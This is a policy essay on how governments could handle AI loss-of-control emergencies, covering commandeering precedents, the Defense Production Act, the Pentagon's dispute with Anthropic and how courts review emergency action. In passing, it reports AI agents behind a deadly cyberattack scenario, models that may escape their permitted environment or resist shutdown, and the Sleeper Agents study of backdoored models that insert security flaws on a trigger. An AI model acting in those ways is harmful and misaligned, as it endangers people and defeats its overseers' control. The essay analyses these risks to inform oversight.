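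### Finding the right cause

A government can recognise a real emergency and still choose the wrong response. In RAND's exercises, participants played the president's senior security advisers after a cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. They did not know who was behind it. They wanted to mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait if China was responsible, but to work with China to lock down networks if it was a rogue AI agent that had to be stopped before it spread, and they could not do both. A week later in the scenario, they learned that AI agents were responsible.

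Four two-hour games are good evidence of what officials would want to know, though they can't predict how a real cabinet would behave. The participants also looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of power and water systems and isolating data centres that might be compromised. Emergency powers could be limited to steps like these until someone has established the cause.

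The technical assessment must also establish whether a shutdown order would still work. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) separates incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. If it is impossible, he argues, the priority is resilience, which means limiting what the AI system can attack.

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), another RAND report, found no clear threshold for when a loss of control should set off an emergency response. It recommends that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it. Developers would write and rehearse escalation procedures, while governments would consider mandatory reporting, protect whistleblowers and track large computing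 resources. Whistleblower protection might have helped in the German wiki case, where employees knew about the incident before the public did. None of these measures requires an emergency power, and a legislature could pass the ones that need legislation at any time.

### Who should certify the facts

The developer knows most about its model, but it has an interest in playing down its own incidents and perhaps in exaggerating a competitor's. The executive may want the power that a finding of danger would give it. In June, Commerce relied on its own evaluation when it acted against Anthropic, and outsiders could not check that evaluation. Outside experts have less at stake, but they see only what the company lets them see. METR and Redwood Research could correct OpenAI's account of the July attack only because OpenAI had opened its logs to them. Some evaluators also depend on developers for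 access to future models, and others have spent years warning about the danger they would have to judge.

Putting evaluators inside the companies before a crisis would solve part of this problem, because they could read the logs directly and would not have to negotiate access while a model was spreading. Bureau of AI argues that a reviewer who can see only what the lab selects is external but not independent. It also reports that California recently enacted a law creating independent verification organisations and another setting up a state registry of AI auditors. Evaluators who work beside a company's staff for years may come to share their view of what is normal. Rotating them would help, as would having them report to an agency that cannot issue emergency orders.

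These evaluators should certify only whether the model has left its permitted environment, whether it is still running, and whether the developer can stop it. A second group from outside government could confirm the finding or record its dissent, and the developer could attach a reply. The official would then decide whether those facts justified an order. This division of roles roughly follows that of the Roman dictatorship. If the two groups disagreed, the official could still order the developer to preserve its logs and cut the model's network connections for a day or two while both groups looked again.

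## Taking control of private companies, from wartime seizures to AI labs

The developer's own staff will almost always have to carry out an order to cut a model's network connections. Governments have long made companies do things they would not have done freely. This is called commandeering, and it includes seizing private property and compelling a company to produce something or provide a service. Nearly all the precedents come from shortages, when the government wanted more steel, trains or ventilators, whereas in an AI crisis it might want a company to stop what it is doing.

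### Four degrees of control

Under a priority order, a company sells its usual products but fills the government's orders first. Under compelled production, it must accept a contract it might have refused. Under government direction, the owners keep the company, but officials instruct its managers or veto their decisions. In an outright seizure, the government takes possession of the business and runs it, usually leaving legal title with the owners.

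| Degree | Example | Legal basis | Payment | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority order | Supplies for Covid-19 vaccine makers in the US, from 2020 | Defense Production Act | The contract price | Officials withdrew priority from three of the makers in June 2021 |
| Compelled production | Ventilators from General Motors, 2020 | Defense Production Act | A $489 million contract | GM and its partner delivered 30,000 ventilators in about five months |
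| Direction, owners in place | British Steel, from April 2025 | Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act | No sum fixed in the act; the government paid to keep the works running | Still in force at the end of 2025 |
| Outright seizure | US railroads, 1917 to 1920 | Army spending act of 1916 | A yearly rent based on past income | Owners got them back on March 1, 1920 |

Even a priority order can hurt people who have to wait longer as a result. American vaccine makers got priority for filters and pumps that foreign manufacturers also needed. In April 2021 the head of the Serum Institute of India, the world's largest vaccine maker, publicly asked President Biden to allow raw materials to leave the United States.

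The GM case involved less compulsion than it seemed to. GM was already preparing to build ventilators with a small manufacturer, Ventec, when President Trump ordered it to accept a government contract. No court had to decide whether the government can make a carmaker produce medical equipment against its will.

### The railroads and Montgomery Ward

In 1917 competing American railroads sent war freight to eastern ports faster than ships could take it away, and loaded cars backed up far inland. President Wilson took possession of the railroads on December 28 under a law Congress had passed the year before, in peacetime. In March 1918 Congress passed a law that set the rent at each railroad's average operating income over the three years to June 1917 and required the government to return the lines within 21 months of a peace treaty. Federal control cost the Treasury more than a billion dollars,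 but Congress had authorized it, set the terms of payment and limited how long it could last.

Franklin Roosevelt seized dozens of plants during the Second World War, mostly to end strikes or overrule employers who defied the War Labor Board, which settled labour disputes. From June 1943 he could rely on the War Labor Disputes Act. Owners had a claim to fair compensation, and the Supreme Court held in 1951 that the government had to compensate a coal company for a loss it caused while running the company's mine. Truman tried to seize the steel mills in 1952 without a statute authorising it, and the court stopped him.

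Montgomery Ward, a chain of shops and mail-order warehouses, was an unusual target. Its chairman, Sewell Avery, refused to extend a union contract as the board had ordered. The government took over the Chicago premises on April 26, 1944, and the next day soldiers carried Avery out of his office. Officials handed the premises back on May 9, when the union won an election. Avery still refused to comply, so in December the Army took over Ward properties in seven cities. In January 1945 a federal judge ruled the seizure unlawful because the act covered production and Ward was a retailer. An appeals court reversed that ruling in June, and the Army left in October before the Supreme Court could rule.

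An AI lab could easily raise Avery's objection, because it is arguable whether training a model, or letting customers use one, counts as production under a law written for plants and mines. The Army's months at Ward also show that soldiers can remove a chairman without winning over the managers who know how the business runs.

### British Steel and Nexperia

Two governments took control of companies in 2025, in peacetime and without buying them. British Steel's Chinese owner, Jingye, had stopped buying enough raw material for the two blast furnaces at Scunthorpe, the last in Britain making steel from iron ore. A furnace that goes cold may never run again, so ministers had to act quickly. Parliament returned from recess on Saturday, April 12, and passed the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act that day. The act lets a minister direct a steel company in England to keep its equipment working,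 and makes it a crime to disobey. If the company refuses, officials can enter the site, by force if necessary, and keep the equipment working themselves.

This is a better precedent for an AI emergency than the railroads. Parliament moved within a day, as quickly as Congress did after Pearl Harbor, and gave ministers power over one industry for one purpose. But it set no end date, despite the opposition's demands for a sunset clause. By the end of 2025 the government had put in more than £200 million, and Jingye still owned the company.

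Nexperia makes simple chips that go into almost every car. On September 30, 2025, the Dutch economy minister invoked a 1952 law on the supply of goods for the first time, to take a veto over the company's decisions. He feared that its Chinese owner, Wingtech, would move technology and production out of Europe. Ordinary production could continue. A Dutch court separately suspended the chief executive and transferred control of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia to others. Wingtech kept ownership, received no payment and threatened to seek compensation.

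On paper this was one of the lightest forms of government direction. But Nexperia finished most of its chips in China, and within days China blocked their export. Carmakers in several countries ran short of parts, and some cut production. The minister suspended his order on November 19 after talks with China, though the court's measures stayed in place. Taking charge of a company's head office does not give a government control of its operations abroad, which would matter for an AI company with data centres in several countries.

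### What the Defense Production Act allows

The main American law for directing industry is the Defense Production Act (DPA), which Congress passed in 1950 for the Korean War. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes the DPA's three surviving parts. Title I lets the government make companies accept its orders and fill them before others. Title III lets it pay companies to expand production. Title VII, among other things, lets it gather information and arrange voluntary agreements with industry.

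The original Defense Production Act (DPA) also allowed the government to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. The DPA therefore covers the two milder degrees of control and gives no general power to seize a company.

The president can use Title I of the Defense Production Act without a declared emergency. The president need only consider an order "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense", although controlling the civilian market for a material also requires a finding that it is scarce and essential. The definition of national defence has grown so wide that Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, calls the law a general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention.

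H.R. 7688, a House bill, would restore some of the missing trigger by limiting Title I to a national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency that the government has declared. It would also limit control of the civilian market for any material to one year, with a single extension of up to 180 days (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). A committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April. The declaration requirement would restrain a president less than it seems to, since a president can declare a national emergency alone.

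President Biden applied the DPA to AI in his October 2023 executive order, which required developers of the largest models to report on their training runs, safety tests and how they protected their weights. He relied on the power to collect information in Title VII, so companies had to answer questions but did not have to change a model. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A reporting requirement like this would have helped in July 2026, when officials had no regular way to learn what was happening inside OpenAI.

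Most of the DPA expires on December 11, 2026, unless Congress renews it. A stopgap spending law moved the date from September 30 (Congressional Record, 2026). The law passed the Senate 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026). The DPA also lapsed in October and November 2025. During that lapse, according to the law firm Haynes Boone, agencies could not issue new priority contracts but could arguably still place orders under existing ones. A few sections never expire, including one that protects companies from liability for harm that results from obeying a DPA order.

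### The Pentagon's threat against Anthropic

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until that Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms or face an order under the Defense Production Act (DPA). Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon barred the use of its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and Hegseth wanted one that allowed "any lawful use". Bloomberg Law's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026) called the steps he was considering unprecedented.

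*What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that whether the law would have supported him depends on exactly what the order demanded. Putting the Pentagon ahead of other customers for a product that Anthropic already sells is plainly legal. It is harder to determine whether Claude without the contractual limits counts as the same product.

The government could argue that Claude without Anthropic's limits is the same product, because the weights and abilities would not change. It could also argue that the Defense Production Act (DPA) lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary, which might include the conditions of sale. Anthropic could answer that the limits are part of the service and that it doesn't sell Claude to anyone without them. The act does not clearly require a company to supply something it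 doesn't normally sell, and a Commerce Department regulation lets companies reject orders for such things unless the department directs otherwise. Rozenshtein thinks the broad wording on allocation arguably favours the government. That seems right, but few courts have interpreted the wording, because presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War.

An order to retrain Claude without its safety restrictions would be harder to defend, since a retrained model looks much more like a new product. The government's best textual argument is that the act's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology. But the Supreme Court has become sceptical of presidents who claim vast powers under vague statutes, as its February ruling on tariffs showed. Anthropic could also argue that training a model is a form of speech and that forced retraining would make the company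 express values it rejects, but no court has settled that question.

Hegseth never issued the order. On February 27 Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth said he would label the company a supply-chain risk, which led Anthropic to sue. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon that night. The government probably dropped the DPA because it had found other suppliers and could stop buying from Anthropic without the cooperation of the company's engineers. The two threats were also hard to reconcile because, as Rozenshtein points out, it is difficult to call a company a danger to the supply chain while claiming that national defence cannot do without it.

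The dispute was over contract terms and involved no emergency. The Pentagon could threaten compulsion anyway because the conditions for invoking Title I are so weak. Rozenshtein argues that Congress should have set the rules for military AI. He also quotes James Baker, a former military appeals judge, on how a power can give officials enough leverage to get their way even if they never use it. Anthropic did not give in, but a smaller company might have.

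### How an AI lab differs from a railroad

A railroad is about the easiest business a government could seize, because the track can't be moved, thousands of people already know how to run the trains, and anyone can see whether the trains are moving. An AI lab has few of these advantages.

Anyone with access to model weights can copy them, so officials who take over a lab's servers can't be sure they hold the only copy. Copying also makes seizure easier in one way, because the government could take a copy of the weights and leave the company's own in place, which isn't possible with a physical asset such as a locomotive.

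A lab's staff are harder to seize than the company itself. American miners used to say that you can't dig coal with bayonets, and AI researchers have better outside options than miners did. When OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and he was back within five days. A government that took over a lab might face a similar revolt, depending on what it wanted the staff to do. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI research. Many of them would presumably help to contain a dangerous model, but far fewer would help to remove a model's safeguards.

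Many labs also rent much of their computing power. Officials who seized such a lab would acquire its model weights, offices and cloud contract, but not the rented computers. This may make a shutdown easier, because the cloud provider can switch off the computers if the lab refuses. The government would then also need authority over the provider, and an order that doesn't cut off the provider's other customers.

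The biggest difference is that governments have nearly always commandeered companies to keep something running. In one exception, the War Production Board closed most American gold mines in October 1942 so that their workers would move to mines producing copper and other war metals. It used a wartime power over materials and facilities much like the one now in Title I. The Supreme Court ruled in 1958 that the government owed the mine owners nothing, because it had stopped the mines without taking possession of them.

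A president could cite the gold mines as a precedent for shutting down a model under the DPA, but the board closed them to free up scarce labour and equipment. An order to stop a model because it is dangerous would not allocate any resources. The ruling on payment is more likely to matter, because it suggests that a company could get compensation if the government seized its model, but possibly nothing if the government ordered it to switch the model off. The government would then owe little for a shutdown ordered on a false alarm. A statute could correct this by promising compensation whenever an emergency order turns out to have had no basis.

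### Which degree of control fits which crisis

If a company loses control of an AI model, the government needs the people who built it, so it should leave them in their jobs and give them a few specific instructions. The British steel act, which lets officials enter the building only if the company disobeys, is a reasonable template, but the power should last only days. Seizing the whole company would waste time on payroll and management. It makes sense only if the company's leaders refuse to act or investigators suspect them of causing the danger. It would also leave the government in control of a powerful model.

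Taking over the developer would do almost nothing about stolen weights, because the thief already has a copy. The government would need limited help from many hosting firms and cloud providers at once, and from the developer, whose staff could explain how to recognise the model. Existing law only partly covers compelling companies to provide this help. Police would use an ordinary search warrant to seize the thief's own computers.

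Priority orders, which the DPA already provides, are the natural tool for responding to an AI-run attack on infrastructure. The government could use them to get replacement equipment to a damaged power company ahead of other customers, and to give security teams priority access to computing and AI models.

But priority access would not have helped Hugging Face in July, when the safety filters on commercial models blocked its investigation. An order to supply a model without those filters would revive the dispute between Hegseth and Anthropic over what counts as the same product. If the developer already offers vetted security firms a version with looser filters, the order covers an existing product and should stand. Otherwise, the government may be demanding a new product in the middle of an attack. Developers could avoid this by preparing a version for defenders in advance.

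### Relying on companies to stop themselves

Companies can act faster than any government order. OpenAI blocked its ExploitGym test on July 20 without waiting for one. A company can also slow down before anything goes wrong, as Anthropic did. In September its chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up (Amodei, 2026). On November 30 he announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights.

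*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. As an experiment, Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to improve future models. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei also wants legislation.

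Critics thought this was far too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared it to slowing a car from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a forecasting model and found that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by about 37 days. The effect is small because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is nearly as good. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomed the essay as a step in the right direction but argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which probably requires an agreement with China.

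These criticisms concern a lasting danger, which one company's voluntary delays can't remove. In an acute crisis, a company might need to stop for only a few days, and Anthropic has shown that it will accept some cost without an order. But it made those delays at times it chose and for reasons it agreed with. In June, when Anthropic disputed the government's evidence, it took two models offline only because the Commerce Department ordered it to. Whoever was right about the danger, voluntary action is least reliable when the company and the government disagree about the facts.

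Competition is the other weakness. The employees' statement says that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and companies that agree to slow down together may break antitrust law. Title VII of the DPA partly addresses this by letting the president sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors when he finds a possible direct threat to national defence. Companies that follow such an agreement gain a defence against antitrust suits. This power does not expire on December 11, but agreements are slow to set up. The Federal Emergency Management Agency's agreement for medical supplies during Covid-19 was not in place until August 2020, months into the pandemic, so AI companies would have to negotiate theirs before they needed it.

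## How courts review emergency action

A company that refuses to cooperate because it thinks the government has its facts wrong can also go to court. Anthropic did so in March 2026, and its two lawsuits against the Pentagon have so far produced opposite results, partly because the judges disagreed about how much to defer to the government. Judicial deference means that a court accepts the executive's judgment of facts or necessity without fully examining the question itself. Courts nearly always defer somewhat in an emergency, but how much depends on what they have to decide.

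### Four separate questions

Someone who challenges an emergency measure may ask a court to decide whether there is an emergency, whether the measure is needed, whether any law permits it, and whether it violates someone's rights. Courts defer to the government most on the existence of an emergency and the need for the measure, because both depend on predictions and often on secret intelligence. They defer less on legal authority and rights, since interpreting legal texts is a judge's ordinary work.

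Britain's highest court, then the House of Lords, took these questions one by one in 2004, in a case about foreign terrorism suspects in Belmarsh prison. After September 11, Parliament had let the home secretary detain such suspects without trial if he could not deport them, and Britain had derogated from the right to liberty. Eight of the nine judges accepted there was an emergency, some with misgivings. Lord Bingham thought this was largely a political judgment, on which the government deserved more latitude. But eight of the nine also ruled against the detentions. British suspects, who posed a similar threat, remained free, so the judges could conclude without secret intelligence that the government had not shown it had to lock up the foreigners.

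A legislature can make the existence of an emergency easier to review by defining the term, as Canada's Emergencies Act does.

### The American Civil War

In April 1861 Abraham Lincoln let the army suspend habeas corpus, a prisoner's right to have a judge decide whether the detention is lawful. Soldiers arrested John Merryman, a Maryland militia officer suspected of destroying railway bridges. Chief Justice Roger Taney ruled in *Ex parte Merryman* that only Congress could suspend the right. Lincoln and the army ignored the ruling. Merryman got out on bail in July, and the government never tried him.

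Lincoln had also blockaded Southern ports before Congress authorised a war. In the *Prize Cases*, the owners of captured ships argued that the blockade was illegal without that authorisation. The Supreme Court ruled against them 5 to 4. The majority said it was up to the president to decide whether the rebellion was large enough to count as a war, and that courts had to accept his decision.

The court was much firmer in *Ex parte Milligan*. A military commission had sentenced Lambdin Milligan, an Indiana lawyer, to hang for conspiring against the Union. The justices ordered his release because Indiana's civilian courts had been open throughout. The court ruled in 1866, after the war had ended, and Justice David Davis admitted that the "temper of the times" had not allowed calm deliberation during the fighting.

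### Two wartime surrenders

In 1942 the US Army ordered everyone of Japanese descent to leave the West Coast and sent more than 100,000 people to camps. Fred Korematsu, a welder born in California, was convicted for staying. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction by 6 to 3 in *Korematsu v. United States*, accepting the Army's claim that it had no time to separate the loyal from the disloyal. In 1983 a federal judge vacated the conviction because government lawyers had withheld intelligence reports that contradicted the Army's account of the danger.

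The Supreme Court disowned the decision only in 2018, calling it "gravely wrong the day it was decided" in *Trump v. Hawaii*. In the same case, the Court deferred to the president on national security and upheld his ban on travel from several mostly Muslim countries.

British judges deferred even more to the government in *Liversidge v Anderson* (1941). A wartime regulation let the home secretary detain anyone he had "reasonable cause to believe" had hostile associations. Robert Liversidge asked what the cause was. The House of Lords held by 4 to 1 that the home secretary only had to think he had reasonable cause. The judges deferred to him on the meaning of words, on which a minister has no special knowledge. Lord Atkin, dissenting, called his colleagues "more executive minded than the executive", and in 1979 the Lords conceded that he had been right.

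### Youngstown and Jackson's three categories

President Truman seized most of America's steel mills in April 1952, hours before a strike that he said would endanger troops in Korea. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*, six of nine justices ruled that he had no authority to do so. No statute allowed the seizure, and Congress had declined to grant such a power in 1947, so the justices could rule against him without disputing that a steel shortage would be dangerous.

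Courts still use the three categories in Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion:

1. If Congress has authorised the action, the president's power is at its greatest, because he has his own powers and whatever Congress can delegate.
2. If Congress has neither authorised nor forbidden it, he is in a "zone of twilight", where the result depends on the circumstances.
3. If the action goes against the will of Congress, his power is "at its lowest ebb". He wins only if the Constitution gives him a power that Congress cannot take away.

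Jackson put the steel seizure in the third category. An order to switch off an American AI model would probably start in the second, since no statute clearly allows or forbids it. If Congress debated a shutdown power and voted it down, the order would move towards the third. Jackson also suspected that the framers left out a general emergency power because they thought such powers "would tend to kindle emergencies".

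### Detention after 2001

Yaser Hamdi, an American citizen captured in Afghanistan, spent more than two years in military jails without charge. The government's evidence was a nine-paragraph statement by a Pentagon adviser. In *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004), the Supreme Court held that Congress had authorised such detentions, but that Hamdi had a right to know the factual basis for his detention and to rebut it before a neutral decision-maker. The government sent him to Saudi Arabia that October instead of proving its case.

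In *Boumediene v. Bush* (2008), the US Supreme Court held by 5 to 4 that foreign prisoners at Guantánamo Bay could challenge their detention in federal court. A judge then examined the evidence against Lakhdar Boumediene and five others. He found that the evidence against five of the six, including Boumediene, came from one unnamed source, and he ordered those five released.

### How late the rulings came

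| Case | Time from measure to ruling | Result | The danger by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Merryman* | 3 days | Against the government, which ignored it | War just beginning |
| *Prize Cases* | 23 months | For the government | War continuing |
| *Milligan* | 18 months | Against | War over for almost a year |
| *Liversidge* | 17 months | For | War continuing |
| *Korematsu* | 2½ years | For | Army had just announced the end of the exclusion |
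| *Youngstown* | 8 weeks | Against | War continuing |
| *Hamdi* | 2½ years | Partly against | Fighting continuing in Afghanistan |
| *Belmarsh* | 3 years | Against | Continuing; bombers killed 52 people in London seven months later |
| *Boumediene* | 6½ years | Against | Much reduced |

Most of the firm rulings came after the danger had passed, or at least after the fear had faded. *Youngstown* is the main exception. The steel companies could afford good lawyers, and the courts could move quickly because the dispute was about law and there were few facts to establish. An AI company could also afford good lawyers, but if it denied that its model was dangerous, a court would also have to decide whether it was.

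### A statistical test

Nine famous cases are a poor sample. *The Supreme Court During Crisis* (2005), by Lee Epstein, Daniel Ho, Gary King and Jeffrey Segal, uses a much better one, covering the court's civil rights and civil liberties decisions from 1941 to 2001. It compares wartime decisions with peacetime ones. Since the justices and the kinds of dispute also changed over those years, it matches each wartime case with peacetime cases that had similar features, such as the subject and the court's political leaning.

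They estimated that war made the court about ten percentage points less likely to side with the person claiming a right. Surprisingly, this effect came from cases unrelated to the war, such as ordinary criminal appeals. They found no evidence of an effect in cases about the war itself.

They conjecture that in war cases the justices stop weighing liberty against security and ask whether the president and Congress have acted together, which fits *Youngstown* and *Hamdi*. War cases were also much rarer than other cases, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. If the finding holds for an AI crisis, people with no connection to AI might lose cases they would otherwise have won, and those precedents would remain after the crisis.

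### Churches and tariffs

The pandemic showed how much judicial deference can depend on who the judges are. In May 2020 the Supreme Court refused by 5 to 4 to lift California's limits on church attendance, and Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that elected officials needed wide latitude when facts were uncertain. In November, in *Roman Catholic Diocese of Brooklyn v. Cuomo*, the Court voted 5 to 4 to block New York's limits of 10 or 25 worshippers in areas with outbreaks, though many shops there had no such limits. Covid-19 was spreading faster by then, but Amy Coney Barrett had replaced Ruth Bader Ginsburg. The majority acknowledged that the justices "are not public health experts", but it compared the rules for churches with those for shops, which did not require medical expertise.

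This ruling came only seven weeks after New York announced the limits. The governor had already relaxed them for the churches and synagogues that sued, but the court ruled anyway because he could bring them back.

In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, decided in February 2026, importers challenged tariffs that President Trump had imposed under IEEPA, the emergency law that presidents mostly use for sanctions. He had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and the trade deficit. The Supreme Court held 6 to 3 that the act's power to "regulate" imports does not include a power to tax them. It did not decide whether a trade deficit that had lasted for decades was an emergency. Lower courts had ruled against Trump in May and August 2025, but the tariffs stayed in force during the appeals, and by February the government had collected well over $100 billion from them.

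### Anthropic's two lawsuits

After Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for every lawful purpose, Trump banned the company's products from federal agencies on February 27, 2026. About an hour later, Defense Secretary Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. In early March, he formally designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two statutes.

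A 2010 law covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a military computer system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 defines this risk more broadly, and only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can review decisions under it. Anthropic therefore filed two lawsuits on March 9, one in that court and one in San Francisco.

On March 26, Rita Lin, the judge in San Francisco, blocked Trump's directive, Hegseth's announcement and the designation under the 2010 law. The Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic* (2026) quotes her rejecting the "Orwellian notion" that an American company could be suspected of sabotage for disagreeing with the government.

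On April 8, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 act. The court called the legal questions "novel and difficult" and left them for later, comparing only the harms. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military gets AI during a war. It accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, and sped up the case.

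Lin gave final judgment for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the government's whole rationale was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating the contract. Michael wrote it after Hegseth announced the decision. His main concern in the memo was that Anthropic could switch Claude off during a military operation, but the company has no access to a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government stopped arguing otherwise. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic to say that they were "very close" to a deal. Lin concluded that the government had wanted to punish a critic, but she left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

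The D.C. Circuit ruled 2 to 1 for the Pentagon on September 25. The table draws on Lin's order and on *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a detailed account of the appeals court's opinion from the news site Bot Mutiny.

| Question | Lin, under the 2010 law | D.C. Circuit majority, under the 2018 act |
|---|---|---|
| Was there a danger? | No "articulable basis" to expect sabotage | "Ample support" for finding a risk |
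| Was the measure needed? | The Pentagon never explained why milder steps would fail | The Pentagon could make a "clean break" and avoid a slow inquiry into each use |
| Did the law permit it? | No, it covers covert acts by an adversary | Yes, it covers anyone who may manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever the motive |
| Did it violate rights? | Yes, it was retaliation for speech, and nothing was urgent enough to skip notice | No, the cause was a refused contract term, and notice afterwards was enough |

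The courts disagreed partly because they were applying different statutes. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. But the courts also disagreed about the facts and the constitutional claims, even though both were considering the same company, the same memo and much the same conduct.

Lin has the better argument about urgency. The Pentagon gave itself up to 180 days to remove Claude, so it could surely have waited a week for Anthropic's reply. The majority called any mistake harmless because the company responded later and Hegseth still refused to reconsider. But Hegseth had told the public in February that "this decision is final", and an official is hard to persuade after saying that publicly. The majority's best point is about speech, since the Pentagon would probably have left Anthropic alone if the company had accepted the contract term. That explains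 why the Pentagon wanted a new supplier, but not why Hegseth tried to stop military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, an order that the government later conceded had no basis in statute.

In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson thought Congress had meant deceptive acts, and warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's terms or risk the same label. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticises the majority for favouring a dictionary over Congress's own words.

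On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

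A win may come too late to matter much to the Pentagon's use of Claude. MeriTalk reported that the military and its contractors had to remove Anthropic's software by September 29, four days after the ruling, and that the Pentagon had finished about two thirds of its own transition by June. The April refusal to suspend the designation therefore had more practical effect than the September judgment. A court asked to suspend an AI shutdown order would probably make the same comparison of harms, and the company would usually lose.

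### The argument from opacity

Government lawyers also argued that nobody can read a large model the way an engineer reads a computer program, so no test can prove that its maker has hidden nothing in it. That argument could support almost any emergency order against an AI company. At a July hearing, the lawyers called models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon can't evaluate them like hardware, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. Judge Neomi Rao, who later joined the D.C. Circuit majority, had made a similar point in May, saying "This is a fundamental black box," as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

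Anthropic's own researchers have published evidence that the worry is real. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour.

Lin answered that the same is true of every company's models. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box", and the Pentagon tests each new version and decides when to install it. The D.C. Circuit majority replied that the Pentagon can't use AI "trapped in amber", so it must keep accepting new versions that Anthropic has trained. That dependence is a fair reason to care whether a supplier is trustworthy. But opacity isn't evidence that a particular supplier is untrustworthy, and the models of any company that replaces Anthropic would be just as opaque.

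In an AI emergency, courts should be especially wary of the argument that uncertainty about how a model works internally is enough to justify shutting it down. An official could use that argument against any model, and the company could never produce evidence to rebut it. That uncertainty might justify holding a model for a few days while evaluators study it. They can check its logs and network records without understanding its weights.

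### Speed, secrecy and expertise

The general argument for deference is that judges are slow, can't be trusted with secrets and know little about the subject. Thayer (2026) makes a version of this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He agrees with Lin that the government can't end judicial review by invoking "national security", but thinks she gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product.

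Urgency can justify acting before a hearing, but not delaying the hearing for long. American law already lets officials act before a hearing when a warning would defeat the purpose. Lin's order gives the example of freezing a suspected terrorist group's money, which the group could move if warned. Courts can rule soon after officials act. Lin issued her first ruling 17 days after Anthropic sued, and a judge can grant a temporary order within a day. A statute could require the government to defend a shutdown order in court within, say, 72 hours, and to produce stronger evidence the longer the order lasts.

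Courts can protect secrets by closing the hearing. American judges read classified evidence in private, and in some British cases a security-cleared lawyer, called a special advocate, argues for a person who isn't allowed to see it. Special advocates are a poor substitute for a lawyer who can ask the client about the evidence. An AI company may not need one, because some of its staff may have clearances. Anthropic, for example, had a top-secret facility clearance. Secrecy was no obstacle in its case, because the government put its entire record on the public docket.

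Technical expertise is harder for courts to get. In April the D.C. Circuit told both sides to explain whether Anthropic could affect its models after delivery, a technical question that a neutral specialist could have helped answer. Federal judges may appoint their own experts but seldom do. Because so many AI experts work for AI companies, courts would need a list of independent experts before a crisis. The executive branch is short of AI experts too, which weakens its argument that courts should defer to it.

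Some emergency orders will also end before any court can rule, as the June restrictions on Anthropic's models did after 18 days. Judges usually dismiss such cases but can make an exception when the government is likely to repeat a short-lived measure against the same party. Anthropic's customers could ask for that exception, because Commerce still claims the power to send another letter.

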